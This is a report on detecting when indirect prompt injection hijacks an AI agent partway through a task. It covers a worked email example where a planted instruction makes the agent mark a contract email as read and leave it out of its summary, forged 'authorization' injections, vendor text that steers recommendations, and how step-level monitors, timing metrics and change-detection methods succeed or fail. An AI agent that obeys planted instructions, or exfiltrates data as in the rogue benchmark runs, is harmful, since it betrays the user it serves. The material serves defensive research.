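# Detecting when injected instructions take over an AI agent partway through a task

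## What it means for an agent to be taken over partway through a task

An AI agent is a language model that does a job by using tools. It can search an inbox, open a file, run a command or send a payment, and it chooses which to do next. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, since anyone can write to an inbox it sorts or put up a web page it may visit. If one of those texts contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out as though its user had asked. This is usually called agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats it as the latest version of an old computer security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate the instructions it trusts from the data it takes in from outside.

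The agent often starts the user's task normally, then reads the planted text, does something for the attacker, and sometimes returns to the user's task. Whether an observer could notice the takeover, and at which step, depends partly on definitions that researchers don't all share.

### The loop and the way in

At each step of a task, an agent's model receives one long text containing the system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever deployed the agent), the user's request, and the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model then produces the next action, usually a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as which email to open or which address to write to. A few sentences of reasoning often precede the call. A program outside the model executes the call and appends the result, called an observation, to the text. Then the model runs again. The loop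 stops when the model writes an answer to the user instead of another call. The trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including its reasoning, calls, arguments and results.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, put the loop in one line:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the history at step $t$ (the user's task and all past actions and observations), $\pi$ is the model, and $A_t$ is the action it samples. The formula does not distinguish instructions in the history from information.

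*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of what it called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions where an application will later retrieve them. Earlier work on prompt injection, which means overriding a model's instructions with one's own text, had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page, invisible to the user, affected what the model did. They also described emailing such instructions to a personal assistant that reads the user's inbox.

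Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command in advance and the database treats whatever fills the blanks as a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 note for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model handles all text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The note calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

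Developers wrap each part of an agent's input in markers that give its role (system, user or tool) and train models to rank those roles. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a stretch of text. They found that style influences this assignment more than the marker does, so text that sounds like a user registers as a user's text even when it comes from a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. That is only a correlation, but they also tested the effect of style in an experiment. Forged passages of "reasoning", written to resemble the model's own, succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded them to remove the style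 but keep the argument, success fell to 10%.

It isn't yet clear how permanent the weakness is. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of it to a design choice in standard models, which turn a word into the same vector of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* rotates the data vectors so that the two differ from the start. This gives the model a signal it lacked before but doesn't force the model to use it, so the protection is weaker than a parameterised query.

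### What changes in a hijack

Saying that an agent was "taken over" partway through a task is shorthand for a change in its effective controller, the part of its history that explains its actions. The user's request explains all of the actions until the change, when planted text begins to explain at least some of them. The weights, the system prompt and the user's request stay the same throughout, and the same model samples every action. Because the change is in the context rather than the model, it can also reverse.

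In principle, one can test for takeover by taking the agent's history up to an action, such as opening an email, deleting only the planted text, and sampling the action again. If the agent still opens the email, the user's request was enough to explain the action; if it doesn't, the planted text caused it. The defense that He and colleagues propose is based on a version of this test. They also warn against simply asking the agent why it acted, since a compromised model can produce a plausible justification after the fact.

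In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define instruction attribution as a function that takes an action and returns the inputs whose instructions the agent followed in producing it. They class it as an oracle, which a perfect monitor would need but a real one can only approximate. Under their definition, indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

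Reading the planted text, adopting it, and causing harm are three separate events that people often conflate, and each can happen without the next. An agent that reads an injection and carries on with its job has resisted it. An agent can also adopt an injection and do no damage, because a safeguard blocks the call or the attempt fails. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the related point that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

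Results depend a good deal on how researchers define a successful attack. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts an attack only when a call induced by outside text executes and has a real effect that the user did not authorize; a malicious plan, or a call that a safeguard rejects, doesn't count. CAISI counts a hijack when the agent completes the attacker's task. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a collection of synthetic agent runs with a label on every step, require only one action that serves the attacker. They cite a benchmark of web agents in which simple injections diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. The one-action definition is more useful to someone who wants to intervene, because there may be nothing left to prevent once the attacker's whole task is complete. For monitoring purposes, a hijack is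 therefore an injection after which at least one of the agent's actions serves the attacker's goal.

### One run, step by step

A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox is a fake marketing email that contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The scenario comes from a public attack competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The details of the run below are invented.

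| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the inbox for unread mail | Three messages: a contract, a marketing offer, a meeting change | B |
| 2 | Opens the contract email | "Signed copy due by 5 p.m. tomorrow" | B |
| 3 | Opens the marketing email | A discount offer, with the planted instruction below it | I |
| 4 | Marks the contract email as read | A confirmation | H |
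| 5 | Writes the summary: one meeting has moved, nothing else is urgent | (end of run) | H |

The labels are those of Pinjari and Saint-Germain. B is a benign step, one that serves the user. I is the injection point, the step whose observation carries the planted instruction. H is a hijacked step, whose action serves the attacker. A fourth label, F, replaces I when the agent reads the instruction and refuses it. (They label only tool calls. Counting the final answer as a step, as the table does, matters here because half of the attack happens in the answer.)

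H describes what the agent did, while I describes what it received, because at step 3 the agent's own action, opening an email, was exactly what the user wanted. When step 3 ends, I and F are the same event, and only later steps determine which letter is correct. So at step 3 a live monitor can detect from the planted text that an attack has arrived, but it can't yet determine whether the attack will work.

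The harm, for its part, comes after the run is over, when the user misses the deadline.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain distinguish three shapes that a successful hijack can take. The email run can take any of them, or none:

| Outcome | Labels | What happens in the email run |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B B I H H | As above: every step after the injection serves the attacker |
| Partial hijack | B B I H B B | The agent marks the contract email as read, recognizes the mistake, sets it back to unread and reports the deadline |
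| Delayed hijack | B B I B H B | The agent opens the meeting email first, then marks the contract email as read, then writes a summary that does mention the deadline |
| Resisted injection | B B F B B | The agent opens the meeting email and reports the deadline |

In a full hijack, the takeover starts at a clear point. If the agent carries out the user's task through step 3 and the attacker's from step 4 on, a monitor that flags step 4 as the start of the takeover is correct.

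A partial hijack has two such changes, one in each direction. An alarm at step 5 would correctly flag the run as hijacked, but the agent would no longer be under the injection's control, since by then it is already repairing the damage. A benign label on the later steps doesn't guarantee a repair. If the agent had only gone back to the summary, the contract email would still be marked as read.

The moment of takeover is harder still to identify when the hijack is delayed. Suppose the planted text arrives at step 3 and the first bad action comes at step 5, with an innocent step between them. Something in the model may have already shifted at step 3 without having any effect until later, or step 4 may really have been the user's, with the agent giving way only when it met the text again. The trajectory is consistent with both explanations. The second is quite possible because observations stay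 in the history. As Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) stress in *AGENTSYS*, the model processes an injected instruction again at every later step, which gives the attacker another chance each time. In their tests on tasks with four rounds of tool use, injections that first appeared in round one succeeded 61% of the time, against 15% for round two, 6% for round three and none for round four. Different tasks expose the agent at different rounds, so these figures may partly reflect the tasks, but persistence would predict a decline in the same direction. The moment of a delayed hijack could therefore mean the step where the text came in, the step where the agent acted on it, or some point in between that left no mark on the agent's behavior.

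Real attacks don't have to follow these patterns. The labeling scheme allows only one injection per run, but He and colleagues note that an attacker can spread malicious content over any number of observations. The scheme also doesn't cover a hijack that starts late and never ends.

### What each overseer can see

Someone who oversees the email run may have access to very different amounts of it.

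The user normally sees the final answer, which in this case is a tidy summary with one item missing. It looks fine to anyone who doesn't already know about the contract.

The action log holds the tool calls, their arguments and the observations. Its one revealing line is the call that marks the contract email as read, but email assistants routinely mark messages as read. The competition's designers deliberately chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. The log also contains the planted text, in the body of the marketing email. Dziemian and colleagues think few people will read it there, because real logs are too long and complicated to inspect by hand. The log doesn't record the omission from the summary as an action, so someone can find it only by comparing the summary with the inbox.

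The model's stated reasoning, the text it writes before it acts, may also reveal a takeover. For example, it might write, "the message asks me to mark the contract email as read, so I will do that first." But Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading providers generally don't show raw reasoning to users, and a hijacked agent's account of itself may be false.

The last possibility is to look at the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Only someone who runs the model can do that, which rules out most companies that build agents on another firm's model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports in its title that the activations hold a trace of the injection, which makes them attractive. But exposure means only that the agent has read the injection, so a signal that tracked exposure alone would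 also fire at step 3 of the run in which the agent resists.

All of these overseers also need some knowledge from outside the run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain give the user's employer and contacts for each run, because nobody can tell forwarding something to a colleague from leaking it to a stranger without knowing who the colleagues are.

### Lapses and legitimate instructions

Agents can also drift from their goals without being attacked. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents the goal of maximizing profits, then had them work toward an intermediate goal. The longer they spent on it, the further their later investments strayed from the original goal, though the amount varied widely between models and a more emphatic system prompt reduced it. This kind of drift has no injection point, and there is usually no single observation whose removal would return the agent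 to its original goal.

The deletion test shows whether text in the context influenced the agent, but that influence is a hijack only if the text was an outsider's attempt to direct the agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models held to their goal well under pressure in a stock-trading simulation, yet often drifted when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed. Deleting that history might well restore the original behavior, but no attacker had planted an instruction in it.

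The opposite confusion probably causes a monitor more trouble, since the agent should follow many of the instructions it finds in data. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks the visitor to enter a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's output would fail tasks like that. A user may also write "do what the attached checklist says", and the agent is then doing its job when the checklist determines each action.

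*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* separates the cases by whether a tool output fills in the details of authority the user has already granted or enlarges that authority. Suppose the user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result supplies the file's location, a detail the agent needs to carry out the request. If the same result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an unknown address, following it would add a recipient the user never named. The marketing email also fails this test, because a request to find urgent messages doesn't authorize advertisers to decide which messages are urgent.

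A document can falsely claim authority. OpenAI reproduces an injection from 2025 that was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It said the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them elsewhere, and the attack worked half the time in testing. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) states that authority over a task has to come from someone entitled to delegate it, and that a document doesn't acquire it by appearing in a tool's response. Real delegation may also look different inside the model. *CounterSteer* (2026) found that the internal pattern it associates with injections was weak or absent when the legitimate context had told the model to follow the document.

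A user can delegate only part of a decision to the content an agent reads. He and colleagues observe that the request "email Alice if this page is in English, otherwise Bob" legitimately lets the page decide between two people. An email to Carol would require the page to influence the agent beyond that choice, so it would still be an attack. If the request is instead "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, the attacker only has to add an item to the list. He and colleagues exclude such cases from what their defense tries to stop, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* draws a similar limit. The limit seems fair, because an agent that follows the poisoned list is doing what its user asked, so there is no departure for a monitor to detect.

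The hardest case lies between these. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a vendor could add text to the material about its own product. The text directed the agent to keep that product in focus, connect it to what the agent knew of the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. It changed none of the facts about the product and gave the agent no new permissions, and the user kept the final choice. Yet simulated users approved the vendor's product more often, by 34 to 77 percentage points on average across three test environments. Without the vendor's directions, the recommendation would often change, so by the causal test the agent was working for the vendor. But the user wanted a suitable product and got a plausible one, so the two-part definition of Siu and colleagues would probably not count this as a hijack. It does count as one if the test is whether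 an action serves the attacker's goal. A monitor that checks actions only against the user's request would still have little reason to flag it.

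## Measuring whether a monitor catches the moment

Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent that pays invoices send money to an attacker at step 6 of a 20-step run. One monitor raises an alarm at step 6, before the payment goes out, and another does so at step 20. Researchers usually score monitors by accuracy over whole runs, the share of runs they correctly label good or bad. The two monitors tie on that measure and on recall, the share of bad runs that set off an alarm.

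The company can still use the late alarm to identify which payment to dispute and which supplier's file to distrust. How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An alarm one step after a bank transfer might be too late to prevent the harm, but in the email run an alarm an hour after the run would still prevent it, because the user has until the next afternoon to sign the contract.

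### Three measures of timing

*StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of timing and a collection of coding-agent runs to test them on. Each bad run has a divergence step, $s_r$, where the agent first does something it shouldn't. The monitor receives one step at a time, before the step executes, and only its first alarm, at step $s_d$, counts.

The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected runs in which the alarm comes at the divergence or within $k$ steps after it. If $D$ is the set of bad runs that set off an alarm, then

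$$\text{EIR}_k = \frac{|\{\text{runs in } D : s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k\}|}{|D|}$$

The main results use $k = 3$. The lower limit excludes alarms that come before the divergence, because these are false alarms that happen to occur in a run that later diverges. An earlier version of the paper counted any alarm at or before the divergence as early, so a monitor could have earned a perfect score by raising an alarm at step 1 of every run.

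The Intervention Gap is the average delay, with its sign:

$$\text{IG} = \text{mean over } D \text{ of } (s_d - s_r)$$

A negative gap means the alarms came too early on average. An alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero, so the gap means little without the Early Intervention Rate.

Tokens Saved measures how much of the bad part of a run an alarm would have prevented. With $|s_i|$ for the length of step $i$ in tokens and $n$ for the last step, it is

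$$\text{Tokens Saved} = \frac{\sum_{i=s_d}^{n} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=s_r}^{n} |s_i|}$$

averaged over the runs in which the alarm came at or after the divergence. It treats all tokens alike, so a one-line command that deletes a database weighs less than a long, harmless log message.

The Early Intervention Rate counts only the bad runs that a monitor detects, so a monitor that detects one bad run in a hundred scores 1.0 if it catches that one in time. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all bad runs caught in time, which is probably the number an operator cares about most.

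### What StepShield found

Felicia and colleagues had language models write 9,429 runs. They started from a catalog of 127 incident patterns, drawn mainly from misbehavior that team members had seen while running coding agents at work, such as an agent that copied API keys to an outside server during a data migration. The other patterns came from public databases of attack techniques and reports of AI failures. For each run, they gave a model a task and told it either to behave cleanly or to go rogue. If it was to go rogue, they also told it what to do wrong and at which step. Runs had 3 to 20 steps, and the rogue behavior could begin anywhere from the second step to the second-to-last.

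The labels therefore come from the instructions given to the model. To check them, a second model tried to find the divergence on its own, and four authors reviewed every run where it disagreed with the label, plus a 20% sample of the others. Their agreement on the divergence step, corrected for chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

The main comparison uses only 216 of the 9,429 runs. Half of these are rogue, and all come from incident templates that nobody had used to develop the detectors. Of the other runs, 1,278 are matched pairs of rogue and clean runs for development, and 7,935 form a large test set in which 8.1% are rogue.

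The researchers compared four detectors. StaticGuard searches each step for 847 text patterns, and ConstraintGuard enforces 23 categories of rules, such as a ban on writing files outside a given folder. LLMJudge uses a language model to judge whether a step is safe, given the steps just before it. HybridGuard runs StaticGuard first and sends only the uncertain steps to LLMJudge. In the table, "caught in time" is recall multiplied by the Early Intervention Rate.

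| Detector | Recall | Early Intervention Rate | Caught in time | Mean gap (steps) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86% | 0.23 | 20% | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24% | 0.08 | 2% | −5.3 | 25.0% |
| HybridGuard | 76% | 0.40 | 30% | −2.7 | 44.4% |
| LLMJudge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 0.89 | 85% | −0.4 | 5.6% |
| LLMJudge (o4-mini) | 88% | 0.97 | 85% | not given | 0.9% |
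| LLMJudge (Claude Opus 4) | 93% | 0.93 | 86% | not given | 5.6% |

StaticGuard raised an alarm on 93 of the 108 rogue runs, a recall of 0.86, but only about 21 of those alarms fell within the three-step window. Its Early Intervention Rate was therefore about 0.20 (0.86 × 0.23), no better than the 0.24 from flagging every run at a random step. Most of its alarms went off before anything had gone wrong, five steps early on average, because its patterns also match ordinary code. It flagged more than three-quarters of the clean runs too.

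The scoring is a little harsh on StaticGuard because it gives no credit for a second alarm at the right step. That's fair if the first alarm halts the agent, but less fair if alarms only go into a log for someone to read later.

Acting on a premature alarm can also cause harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied monitors that step in when they predict an agent will fail, with no attacker involved. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded. Sending the agent back often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching needlessly, which set off further interventions.

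LLMJudge did much better. With GPT-4.1-mini it flagged 103 rogue runs, 92 of them within the window, and its median gap was zero. Its Tokens Saved was 91%, compared with 79% for StaticGuard, but StaticGuard's figure leaves out all of its premature alarms. The three judge models caught nearly the same number of rogue runs in time and differed more in false alarms. The o4-mini judge flagged only one clean run but missed 12% of the rogue ones. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

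The GPT-4.1-mini judge's timing was perfect on destructive actions but weaker on data exfiltration (0.78) and privilege escalation (0.72), with about 18 runs in each category. Exfiltration is a common aim of injection attacks, so its lower score may be more relevant here. Three security engineers who read 100 rogue runs step by step reached a joint Early Intervention Rate of 0.92. They saw no clean runs, so their false-positive rate could not be measured.

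Vendors have started to cite StepShield. Capsule Security claims that its system reached 98% accuracy on the benchmark and caught violations at the step where they occurred, according to SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026). The article doesn't give an Early Intervention Rate or a false-positive rate, so the table above can't include the system.

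### How far the figures carry over to hijacks

The held-out set is small. With 108 clean runs, one false alarm is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 5%. The set is large enough to distinguish LLMJudge from StaticGuard (the 95% intervals for their Early Intervention Rates are 0.82 to 0.94 and 0.15 to 0.32), but not to rank the three judge models reliably.

A bigger worry is that the results change so much on other runs from the same project. On the 1,278 paired runs, LLMJudge with GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 62%, an Early Intervention Rate of 0.59 and a false-positive rate of 36%. That works out to 37% of rogue runs caught in time, compared with 85% on the held-out set. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in the paired set came from the templates used to develop the detection patterns, which made them artificially easy for StaticGuard and artificially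 hard for LLMJudge. This is plausible for StaticGuard, but it's less clear why it should hold for a judge that only reads the steps. The paired figures are also a bit doubtful, because the earlier version of the paper gives the same four Early Intervention Rates even though it defines the rate differently.

The three-step window is also generous for such short runs. Under the rules for generating the runs, the window reaches the end about 44% of the time, and in those cases even an alarm at the last step counts as early. On the paired runs, narrowing the window to one step cut LLMJudge's rate from 0.59 to 0.34.

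StepShield's main limitation for studying injection is that its misbehavior starts in the agent, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out. Each step contains an action and the agent's reasoning, but no tool output that could carry planted text. The model that wrote the reasoning also knew it was supposed to misbehave, so the reasoning may contain clues that a hijacked agent's wouldn't.

Applying the measures to hijacks requires deciding how to count an alarm raised when the planted text arrives, an issue that didn't arise in StepShield. If the divergence in the email run is the first hijacked action, at step 4, then an alarm at step 3, when the planted text arrives, counts as premature, just like an alarm about nothing, even though it would be the earliest useful warning. Measuring from step 3 instead would give a monitor credit for noticing text that the agent might have ignored anyway. It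 seems better to report alarms at the injection point separately. Existing scores for hijacks mostly measure location. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), for instance, checks whether a detector names the exact injection point and how far its hijacked span overlaps the true one, but the detector reads finished runs.

### How many alarms are real

Even a prompt alarm is only useful if the person who receives it has reason to believe it. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how many runs are bad to begin with. If $\pi$ is the share of bad runs, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

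$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Take a monitor with 98% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate, which is better than most of the detectors above. In a million runs it would produce these alarms:

| | 8.1% of runs are bad | 1 run in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 81,000 | 100 |
| Bad runs flagged | 79,380 | 98 |
| Good runs flagged | 13,785 | about 15,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 85% | 0.65% |

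Both columns describe the same monitor. In the second, a reviewer who investigates every alarm has to open about 154 to find one bad run. At five minutes each, that takes nearly 13 hours. This estimate doesn't include the effect of so many false alarms on the reviewer's attention.

Axelsson (1999) used this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to show that the false-alarm rate limits systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. It also limits monitors here. Raising recall from 98% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, which is 0.65%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 150 times lower. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean runs without a single false alarm, and StepShield's held-out set has 108.

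Nobody knows the rate of hijacks, and it surely varies between agents. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea for the open web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections and found confirmed cases on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. When they had 13 models summarize such pages, the models complied at most 8% of the time. An agent that read one random page per run and complied at that rate would follow an injection about once in 1.5 million runs. But agents don't read random pages, a search for known phrases misses new wordings, and a web crawl misses attacks emailed to one company's assistant. One in 10,000 is only an assumption for the arithmetic, though it's probably closer to ordinary use than the proportions in most tests.

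Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. In their own tests, one simple statistical model ranked a random hijacked run above a random unhijacked one 88% of the time, but with 2% of runs hijacked it would raise twelve false alarms for every real one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests classifiers that look for injections in text, shows a similar problem when injections are rare. The best precision in this comparison is 0.893 when one text in ten is an injection, and the same classifier's precision falls to 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

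Monitors that judge every step also have more chances to raise a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector that scores each of an agent's tool calls for signs of an imminent leak, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. About 59% of episodes had at least one flag, and 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends the call to a reviewer, but shutting down the agent at every flag would cut short most episodes. The threshold for halting an agent therefore has to be based on false alarms per run, even when the monitor scores each step.

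One remedy is to require two detectors to agree. If each has 98% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent, then when one run in 10,000 is bad, precision rises from 0.65% to about 30% while recall falls only to 96%. But mistakes are rarely independent, since a harmless email that resembles an attack may well trigger both detectors. Another option is to make the response less disruptive. Users can tolerate far more false alarms if each one asks them to confirm a payment than if it cancels the whole task.

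### Resisted injections and harmless look-alikes

A false-positive rate averages over different kinds of runs in which no injection took over the agent. Most contain nothing suspicious, but some contain an injection that the agent resisted, and others contain legitimate text that resembles an attack, such as a security team's memo that quotes one. Pinjari and Saint-Germain included 1,500 runs with resisted injections and 1,500 with harmless look-alikes in *AgentDrift*. They recommend reporting a separate false-positive rate for each kind, because detectors fail on them for different reasons.

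Look-alikes are common in practice. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web crawl were things like tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. Look-alikes can also fool language models. The ones that Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote fooled the model they used to screen their data.

The statistical model that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary runs, 22% of runs with failed attacks and 39% of look-alikes. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 0.117 if all the other runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all look-alikes. The model and the share of hijacks are the same in both cases, so a developer could triple a monitor's apparent precision just by choosing easier negatives.

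A more basic error is to leave resisted injections out of a test, because a detector can then score well without detecting hijacks. Abbasi and colleagues found an example in recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data of simulated workplace agents. Five fixed strings of attack text appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the runs without an attack, so a rule that searched for those strings separated the two groups almost perfectly. But the strings also appeared in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed, which means the rule was detecting attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

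The difference between detecting an injection and detecting a hijack matters most when the agent resists most injections. If an agent follows 2% of the injections it reads, 98% of the alarms from a monitor that flags every injection will be for ones the agent resisted, even if the monitor never flags harmless text. Those alarms are still useful, because a security team would want to know who is sending the injections. But a hijacked agent should be stopped, while an agent that resisted should be allowed to finish and the source of the injection recorded. Counting resisted injections as attacks overstates the monitor's precision at finding hijacks, and pooling them with ordinary runs hides how often the monitor would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong.

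*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that a detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on the outputs of an agent's tools, and that changing the format alone changed the rate. The paper recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs, then using them to calculate how many tasks the detector would block.

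## Finding a break in the agent's behavior

One way to detect a hijack is to watch for a change in how the agent acts, regardless of what the user asked for. If its steps follow one pattern through step 3 and a different one from step 4, a hijack may have happened in between. Statisticians developed much of the theory for factories, where an inspector needs to notice when a machine starts making bad parts but can't stop the line for every odd one. Their results also show limits on how well this kind of monitor can detect a short hijack.

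### Adding up evidence

The standard method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs two descriptions of the agent. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of a step $x$ when the agent is working for its user, and $p_1(x)$ the probability of the same step when it is hijacked. After each step $x_t$ the monitor works out how strongly that step points to a hijack, $\ell_t = \log p_1(x_t) - \log p_0(x_t)$, and adds the result to a running score that can't fall below zero:

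$$S_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t + S_{t-1})$$

The score starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. A step that is four times as likely from a hijacked agent as from an unhijacked one adds log 4, or about 1.4, and a step with the opposite ratio subtracts the same amount. On average, the score falls during normal steps and rises during hijacked ones. It is never allowed to drop below zero, because a long run of normal steps would otherwise build up a large negative score that the hijacked steps would have to cancel before the monitor could raise an alarm.

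A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of noisy data whose average shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM catches the shift 60 observations after it happens. A threshold of 1 would catch it sooner, but produces a false alarm at observation 112.

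*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives formulas for both sides of the trade-off. In simplified form they are

$$\text{mean steps to a false alarm} \ge e^{h}, \qquad \text{mean delay} \approx \frac{h}{D}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two behaviors, the average amount that a hijacked step adds to the sum. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The delay formula is an approximation that gets better as $h$ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by the usual worst-case measure of delay, so a cleverer way of adding up the same evidence won't help much.

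Setting $h = 9.2$ guarantees an average of about 10,000 steps between false alarms, or one false alarm in every 500 runs of 20 steps. If hijacked steps differ from normal ones by 2 nats each, the average delay before detection is 9.2/2, or about 5 steps. If they differ by only 0.2 nats, the delay is about 46 steps, and most of the runs in this report would end long before that.

Even 2 nats per step isn't enough to detect a brief hijack. The table shows the score for three versions of a run where the first hijacked action comes at step 4. For simplicity, every hijacked step adds exactly 2 to the score and every normal step subtracts 2.

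| Hijack | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to the end | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 (alarm) |
| Lasts two steps | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasts one step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two short hijacks never bring the score close to the threshold, and a few steps later the score no longer reflects them. Lowering $h$ to 4 would catch the two-step hijack, but the guaranteed time between false alarms would fall to about 55 steps, less than three 20-step runs. The original threshold would catch a one-step hijack only if its action were about 10,000 times as likely from a hijacked agent as from a normal one. Transferring the whole account balance to a stranger might reach that ratio, but marking an email as read wouldn't.

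For very short hijacks, there is no reason to combine evidence from several observations. Xie and colleagues describe an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares each observation with a threshold separately. Among methods with the same false-alarm rate, it has the best chance of raising the alarm at the moment of the change. CUSUM does better when a change is small and lasts, because it accumulates weak evidence over time, but this doesn't help when an attacker needs only one payment.

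All of this assumes that the monitor's developer knows both probabilities. The attacker chooses $p_1$, so the developer has to guess it. Xie and colleagues describe how to avoid relying on a single guess, either by taking the best-fitting of many candidate behaviors or by averaging over them. $p_0$ is also hard to estimate, because each of an agent's steps depends on the ones before. A version of CUSUM for dependent data makes both probabilities conditional on the history, but once the attack has arrived, that history contains the planted text. If the developer uses the agent's own model to estimate how likely the next action was, the model will probably assign a fairly high probability to a hijacked action, since it just produced that action after processing the same text.

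### Sequential tests on language models

The closest test of these ideas on a language model's output concerns hallucination, where a model starts writing things its source material doesn't support. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treated the first unsupported token as the change and measured how many tokens passed before an alarm. With 33 measurements per token and one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay in theory is about 1.3 tokens, but the fastest detector took 11.5 tokens. The average unsupported passage is only about 11 tokens long, so an alarm would often come after the passage had ended.

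That delay also covers only the onsets the detector caught. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors in the main comparison caught 21% to 40% of onsets, and the fastest caught 24%.

Most of the improvement over a simple detector came from scoring each token better. Without memory, a linear score took about 31 tokens to detect the change and a nonlinear one took 18. Adding up the evidence as CUSUM does saved another 4.5 tokens. Itkin also found that the learned score used only 0.78 of the roughly 3.5 nats per token that the measurements seemed to contain, and adding more informative measurements didn't change this. An agent's step is much richer than a token, so these figures won't carry over directly. But a developer trying to detect hijacks probably also has more to gain from a better score for each action than from a better rule for combining the scores.

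Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, did apply a sequential test to agents. They start from a verifier, such as a language-model judge, that scores the run after every step. From past runs with known outcomes they estimate how likely the scores so far would be in a run that fails and in one that succeeds, and track the ratio:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}$$

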